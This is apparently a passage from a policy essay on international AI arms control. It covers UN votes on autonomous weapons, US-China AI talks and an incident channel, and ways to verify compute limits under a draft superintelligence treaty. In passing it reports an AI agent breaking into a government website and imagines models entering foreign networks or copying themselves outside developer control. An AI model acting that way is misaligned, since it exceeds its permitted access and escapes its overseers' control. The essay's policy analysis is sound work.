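In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding, so the vote does not show that all of them support a treaty. The count of 98 states is a better measure of support for binding rules, although it includes governments that are merely open to the idea.

Vote totals in the committee were also almost the same in 2026 as in November 2023, when it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions. However, the 2026 text was more demanding, and the opponents had changed. India, which voted against the 2023 resolution, no longer voted against, while the United States, which voted in favour in 2023, no longer supported it. For a treaty, losing the United States matters far more than any of the votes that campaigners gained.

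Nevertheless, 98 states would be nearly enough to start negotiations. The General Assembly approved talks on a nuclear weapons ban in December 2016 with 113 votes in favour. It is harder to say whether a treaty that begins this way changes what armies do.

### Treaties without the great powers

#### Landmines

In May 1996, the CCW's parties disappointed campaigners against anti-personnel mines by tightening the rules on mines without banning them. That October, Canada invited every government that wanted a ban to return within 14 months to sign a treaty banning mines. Delegates finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The treaty came into force in March 1999.

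The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries making anti-personnel mines has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. The treaty seems to have had some influence on the United States, which used hardly any anti-personnel mines after 1991 and for a long time came close to following the treaty's rules outside Korea. However, part of this restraint began before the treaty, and in 2024 the United States supplied such mines to Ukraine.

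Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack and Russia was not bound by the same restriction. Their departure is consistent with a concern for relative gains. Finland accepted a ban that left out Russia until war no longer seemed unlikely.

#### Nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against it. The treaty came into force in January 2021. No state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and no such state or NATO member has joined the treaty. China's nuclear arsenal has grown by more than half since the treaty took effect.

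Supporters answer that they want to make the weapons shameful and never expected quick disarmament. They point to banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make the weapons. That may matter over several decades, but so far the ban has not caused any government to give up a warhead.

The two treaties differ most in what their members had to give up. Many states that joined the landmine treaty owned mines, and some produced them, so the treaty changed their behaviour even though the great powers did not join. Mines also rarely decide wars, whereas governments with nuclear weapons believe their survival may depend on those weapons.

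A treaty on autonomous weapons could resemble either, depending on who joined. The seven states that led in Geneva are not among the leading makers of armed drones, so a treaty limited to states like them would restrict very little. It would matter much more if Germany, France, South Korea or Turkey joined, but each would consider what Russia or some other neighbour was building. Negotiators could improve the chances of these states joining by covering only autonomous weapons that target people, as the landmine treaty leaves anti-tank mines legal. Armies would then keep drones that target vehicles, which are easier to justify both militarily and morally.

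### The summit in A Coruña

Some governments hope that powers unwilling to join a treaty will support a non-binding text. A series of summits on responsible military AI has tested this hope. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, delegates discussed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and careful testing.

Reuters counted 35 signatories among the 85 countries present, or 41%, though it also described them as about a third in the same report. Thirty-five is the best figure for the day, but a later count may be higher because governments can usually add their names to such a text after the meeting.

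Support has fallen, whichever figure is used. About 60 countries endorsed each of the texts from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. This time neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

The United States refused a non-binding text in A Coruña and also resisted a text in Geneva that might create legal duties. Weakening the language therefore does not reliably bring in a reluctant great power. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI had more endorsers, but the United States had written it. Who wrote a text and the views of the president at the time may matter more to the United States than whether the text is binding.

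### Washington and Beijing

Talks between only the United States and China avoid most of these problems. The two governments don't need to win a majority vote, and neither can use a third country's objection as an excuse. They also hold most of the computing power that a limit on frontier AI would cover.

The present talks grew out of trade negotiations. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic consultations in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later at the White House, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

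The two governments described the agreement differently, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) shows:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Shared risks, testing before release, and human authority over important decisions | The technology's risks and benefits |
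| Incidents | A direct way to notify the other side swiftly of a serious incident involving its models | The public summary does not list testing or human authority as separate areas of work |
| Next step | A meeting by November | Another exchange in November |

The difference in names could matter in practice, because "super intelligence" suggests talks about the most advanced systems, where America leads, while "AI" leaves room for China to raise access to chips and the technology's benefits for development. Each government can say at home that the talks are about what it wanted to discuss.

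#### What the channel leaves open

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical accident could look like an attack.

Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's database during a test, much as an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June. American officials would have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report to Beijing. If they reported it, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, and neither side would know whether the other expected an apology, technical details or silence.

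The United States and the Soviet Union faced a comparable problem in 1971, and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Officials could recognise such an incident without a long argument. An AI channel could begin with incidents that are equally easy to recognise, such as a model entering the other country's government or military networks, or copying itself outside its developer's control.

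#### What happened in November

On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date for a separate round.

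Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither government appears to have published any such guardrails. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The most specific result concerned human involvement in military decisions. Bessent announced it the next day and gave two versions of it.

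By early December there was no sign of a separate round. Officials may have met privately, or both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Either way, they have not published a definition of an incident, which was the obvious next step.

As this record shows, two-party talks can move very quickly when both leaders take an interest, but they have no secretariat or published timetable to keep the work going when the leaders turn to tariffs. The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Giving the AI dialogue fixed dates in that plan would be an easy improvement.

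Other countries also have reason to complain, because two governments could agree on a limit that suits their own companies and present it as a global standard. Most countries would probably still be better off with such a deal, since it would restrain the most powerful developers, but they would have had no say in its terms.

### Which route suits which ban

The United States and China should first negotiate limits on frontier AI with each other. They could then take the agreed text to the other countries with advanced chips or strong AI developers. A majority at the UN could adopt a ban on superintelligence without either of them, but that ban, like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, would probably have a hundred members that were never going to build what it prohibits.

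**A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons** also suits negotiation among a small group of states. The United States and China can build on their Lima statement, and Britain and France have made a broader promise than that. Of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, only Russia has made no similar commitment. The General Assembly is a poor place to negotiate this ban because the United States and Russia have voted against a wider version there.

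**A ban on AI help with biological weapons** could go through the Security Council, which can bind every UN member without waiting for ratifications, as it did with Resolution 1540. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If Washington and Beijing first agreed on a text about non-state groups, Russia would be the main obstacle, but it would have to justify a veto that protected terrorists' access to AI. Many governments resented the Council for making law for them through Resolution 1540, so the sponsors should consult widely before a vote.

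Bans on surveillance and social scoring are well suited to a treaty among willing states, because people in those states benefit whatever China does. Consensus would be the worst voting rule for these bans, because it would let the governments with the largest surveillance systems veto them.

**Autonomous weapons** are the hardest case. Moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva now would waste two years of expert drafting and annoy governments, such as South Africa's, that want a treaty negotiated there. Staying with no alternative would give Russia and the United States no reason to make concessions. Supporters could keep working in the CCW until the end of 2028 while the UN General Assembly prepares a conference for 2029, to begin only if the CCW fails to adopt a protocol. The deadline would be credible only if some states that make or use these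 weapons promised to attend. Otherwise, Russia and the United States could simply wait, because the resulting treaty would not affect any army they worry about.

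## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

Whichever forum produces a ban, the states that join it will want to know whether the others are complying with it. They could send inspectors, but inspectors who can find a hidden AI programme can usually learn other useful information too.

### Inspection and secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that attacking or rearming becomes more attractive than keeping the deal.

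Suppose a government will accept a ban only if it has at least a 70% chance each year of detecting cheating. If its rival can safely allow inspections that give an 80% chance, the two can agree on any level between 70% and 80%. If the rival can safely allow only a 50% chance, no level of inspection satisfies both, and they go on arming even though both would prefer the ban.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always make a deal if inspection reveals only whether they are complying. The model probably overstates how much secrecy matters, because it leaves out the long bargaining over terms that Fearon described. But secrecy did serious harm in Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes, yet he kept obstructing visits to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected him personally, the United States was trying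 to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003.

The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty found a way to check compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It instead proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

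#### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies and finds that two properties matter for arms control: how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and companies use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection reveals about their other activities.

A civilian uranium plant looks much like a military one, but the nuclear industry is fairly isolated, so states have let inspectors in. Navies use ships for many purposes, but a battleship is hard to mistake for a freighter, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the naval treaties of the 1920s. Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites are widely used and hard to tell apart from their civilian counterparts. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and the only agreement they found there was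 the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because whatever makes a system military lies deep in its code. That seems right for software, but less so for chips. Their comparison left out components such as microprocessors, and advanced AI chips have more in common with uranium than with drones, because they are expensive, a handful of factories make them, and a frontier developer needs many thousands. But they are less isolated than uranium, since one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army. Inspecting chips should therefore be harder than inspecting reactors, but much easier than finding out what the chips are doing.

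### What outsiders can see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also estimates how easily states could find clusters of AI chips of various sizes. The table gives each cluster's size in Nvidia H100s and the time it would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for training a model.

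| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Can others find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | Nearly 4 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | With great difficulty |

Large clusters of AI chips are easier to detect than small ones, in large part because they use more electricity. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so sixteen use about as much power as a few electric ovens, while 100,000 need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Someone could hide it inside an old aluminium smelter, which uses comparable power, but inspectors could visit the smelters.

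States can also count chips through sales records, because so few companies design and make them. But the count would start out missing the many chips already smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues estimate that number at between 100,000 and a million H100s, enough for one to ten clusters of the largest size in the table.

Outsiders can see very little of how an agency or an army uses a model, as the earlier cases of intercepted data and strike drones showed. Satellite images and power readings would be much the same for an intelligence service sorting phone calls with AI as for a company running a chatbot.

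For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use them rather than what states own, because use has visible effects. But other states can then respond only after the harm is done. A late response might be tolerable for a ban on mass surveillance, where journalists, courts and dissidents would probably find more evidence than foreign inspectors, but it would be useless for a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons.

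### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors must confirm that each declared job is what its owner claims and rule out undeclared jobs.

The time estimates in the table come from Scher and colleagues and from an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

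| Layer | What it could detect | What it might expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Jobs that differ from the declared ones | Everything the chip does, unless the logs stay sealed | Two to five years to develop a version that resists states, then time to make or refit chips |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared job | Models and data, unless a sealed device analyses them on site | Under two years to design and test one type of device |
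| Power meters and similar sensors | Computing that the declared jobs do not explain | Little from the meter, but code and data when inspectors repeat a job | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret sites, training or research | Whatever employees choose to tell | Almost ready |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that do not fit together | Technical knowledge, and who might make a good spy | Almost ready |
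| National intelligence | Hidden sites and programmes | Whatever the spies can get | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully built, but this was a hope, because most of the equipment did not exist when they wrote. They accept that states could evade the technical layers until engineers make much more progress, and that nobody knows how well the human layers would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre would take a far greater risk than an American engineer would.

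#### Auditing a data centre

The sensor layer works like a financial audit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its owner declares which jobs the chips ran, and inspectors rerun a sample of them on a small computer that both sides trust.

Suppose the declared jobs explain 6.9 million chip-hours, leaving 300,000, or 4% of the total, unexplained. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those hours would be enough for a training run slightly above 10²⁴ operations. If the limit were 10²⁶, the data centre could not break it in a month even if it used all its chips for one training run. A strict limit on training therefore needs much more exact checks than a loose one.

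#### Slow cables

Scher and Thiergart find restricting the connections between chips especially promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast cables inside each group and very slow ones leading out. The slow cables could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together.

Inspecting the cables is the closest equivalent in AI to the sensor at the missile plant, because inspectors never see the code. However, better methods of training across distant sites could make these inspections ineffective, and developers want those methods whether or not there is a treaty.

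#### Checking before the technology is ready

If governments agreed, inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification largely because this kind of access can make up for missing technology. But it also exposes more information, so a treaty signed in the next year or two would have to rely on some of the methods that security agencies like least.

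Better technology may not fully solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help states monitor an agreement, but that states can use the same information to gain a military advantage. The methods most worth funding are those that let states answer one question about compliance without learning anything else.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

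Scher and colleagues offer their text as an example and describe its numbers as guesses. It is still unusually useful, because most calls for a ban never get as far as deciding who may enter a building. Its main limits are:

- **Training a new model.** Members ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval in advance, and smaller ones are free.
- **Further training of models that already exist.** The limit is 10²³ operations.
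- **Chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored building. Members have 120 days to register these clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days.
- **Research.** Members restrict work on better general-purpose training methods and on better AI chips.

These limits are strict. Some models from 2025 already exceed the training limit, which is a hundred to a thousand times lower than the reference band suggested in the GCSP piece. The American chip rule of November 2026 applies to clusters roughly 47 times as large.

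The research ban would keep better algorithms from undermining the limit on operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This is more practical than it may seem, because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. The ban is still the weakest part of the plan, because a few people working on new ideas with ordinary computers would leave almost no evidence for inspectors to find.

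#### Who can inspect whom

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. For a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show its code and data to a technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

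The Council decides everything by consensus, including challenge inspections, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes against it within 12 hours. Negotiators could easily copy this rule, but they would first need to add members to the Council, which has only two.

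Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the conflict between verification and secrecy by reporting only whether a state has complied. The draft gives up most of this advantage because the technical body must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. Inspectors on a challenge visit, however, must report only what concerns the treaty.

#### What happens if a state refuses

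A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then order more monitoring, make the member hand over chips or call for sanctions. If the technical body cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. This rule is sensible because it applies without proof of guilt.

But the United States and China can also veto all of these steps. Any member with credible evidence may still take "protective actions" without asking the Council, which reviews them afterwards. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attack, normally as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. If the suspect is the United States or China, it can block the formal procedure at once, and its rival must then choose between imposing its own sanctions and using force.

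#### The clauses each would find hardest

| | Hardest clauses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chinese inspectors can stop American training runs, and members can normally buy AI chips from one another | It would give up its lead and most of its chip controls against China |
| China | No research on better AI chips or ways to make them, and asylum for whistleblowers | Its chipmakers could not catch up, and its officials would see the asylum as an invitation to defect |
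| European Union | Amendments take effect once the Council's members agree | Washington and Beijing could change Europe's obligations without a vote in Brussels |

The Senate would probably insist on an escape clause. Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. The draft treaty allows less intrusive inspection methods at sensitive military sites but does not exempt those sites.

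China would like the clause on buying chips, but it would like the clause on chipmaking machines much less, because their sale would need the Council's consent and therefore Washington's. The same clause would let Washington or Beijing block a sale by the Dutch company ASML. The EU would also have trouble accepting a treaty without the national security exclusion it has insisted on elsewhere.

#### What has changed since 2025

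The draft concentrates on preventing new training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that a later agreement would need more invasive controls on running models. Now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code, a treaty would also have to check how companies use their existing models, which is among the hardest things to verify.

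The early stages that Scher and colleagues propose have held up better. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most dangerous systems and announce large training runs in advance. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September belongs to the second stage. A government could take the other steps without believing that superintelligence is close, and would expose very little by doing so.

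### Biological and chemical weapons

The two conventions on these weapons give the nearest thing to a comparison between a ban without inspectors and a ban with them.

#### A ban without inspectors

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out inspections, partly because Western governments thought the weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

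While it was joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and firm evidence came only in 1989, when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

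The other members therefore took about 14 years to confirm an enormous violation. In the earlier payoff example, a state could safely take ten years to detect cheating only if the prize was small. A person eventually revealed the programme. This supports including provisions for whistleblowers in an AI treaty, but it also shows how long a state might have to wait for one. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

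#### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies accepted routine inspections after pressing for rules that protected their trade secrets. AI companies could accept inspections on similar terms, and a treaty would be much easier to pass with their help than against their opposition.

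The Convention has been much less effective against weapons that states hide. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a very mild punishment. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and six months later attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

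Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand challenge inspections of one another, but by 2025 none had done so. Governments probably fear that a search that found nothing would make a guilty state look innocent, and they do not want to prompt a search of their own sites in return. An AI treaty could reduce this reluctance by making surprise inspections routine, with sites drawn by lot, so that requesting one would not be an accusation.

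An AI inspectorate would probably have a similar record, working well at registered data centres and badly at secret ones. Even so, a state that wanted to cheat would have to keep its project out of registered data centres, which would make the project smaller, slower and more expensive.

### After a breach

An article in War on the Rocks argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, which do not have to end a treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States complained for years without leaving the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down, and the treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002. This approach worked because the half-built radar was no immediate danger, but a secret AI training run might allow much less time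 to respond.

| Response | Who would carry it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Any member | It usually means less information for everyone |
| Sanctions | The Security Council, or governments separately | Vetoes, and losses for the states that impose them |
| Chip denial | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The offender keeps the chips it has |
| Withdrawal | Any member | It frees the offender from the ban as well |
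| Force | A few military powers | It is not credible against a nuclear power |

A state can suspend some of its treaty duties without leaving the treaty. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States then withheld its own data. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. In an AI treaty it would be wiser to suspend benefits, such as access to rented computing power, and keep the inspections going.

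Sanctions from the Security Council would bind every UN member, but any of the five states with a veto could block them. Sanctions have also failed to stop determined states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and continued its weapons program despite years of UN sanctions.

Chip denial would work well against most countries, since they cannot make advanced chips, but less well against China, which is building its own supply. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands seem very unlikely to try it against the United States.

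Scher and colleagues suggest three ways to stop an offender from using chips it already has. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. All new chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. Or states could keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The switches look too dangerous, because a government might use them at the start of a war or hackers might take control of them. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any such action. Shared permission fits that advice better, though an ally could then protect the offender.

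Withdrawal is the easiest way for a state to escape a ban legally. The draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must surrender or destroy its large chip clusters before it leaves. Few states leaving to race ahead in AI would do this willingly. At the speeds in the table, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, in about four months, so the other states would have that long to react if they noticed on the first day.

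There are precedents for using force, such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, which Scher and colleagues mention, but none of their examples involved attacking a state with nuclear weapons. The legal case is also weaker than they suggest. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most international lawyers would not extend that to a training run that might become dangerous months later. Under the draft, members promise in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. It is hard to imagine an American president or a Chinese leader signing that promise about data centres at home.

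If a smaller country broke the ban, the United States and China could together cut off its supply of chips, block its access to rented computing power and avoid vetoing each other's sanctions. These measures would stop almost any country. If the United States or China broke the ban, the other's most believable threat would be to resume the banned work itself. That threat would deter cheating only if each was likely to detect the other's breach in time.
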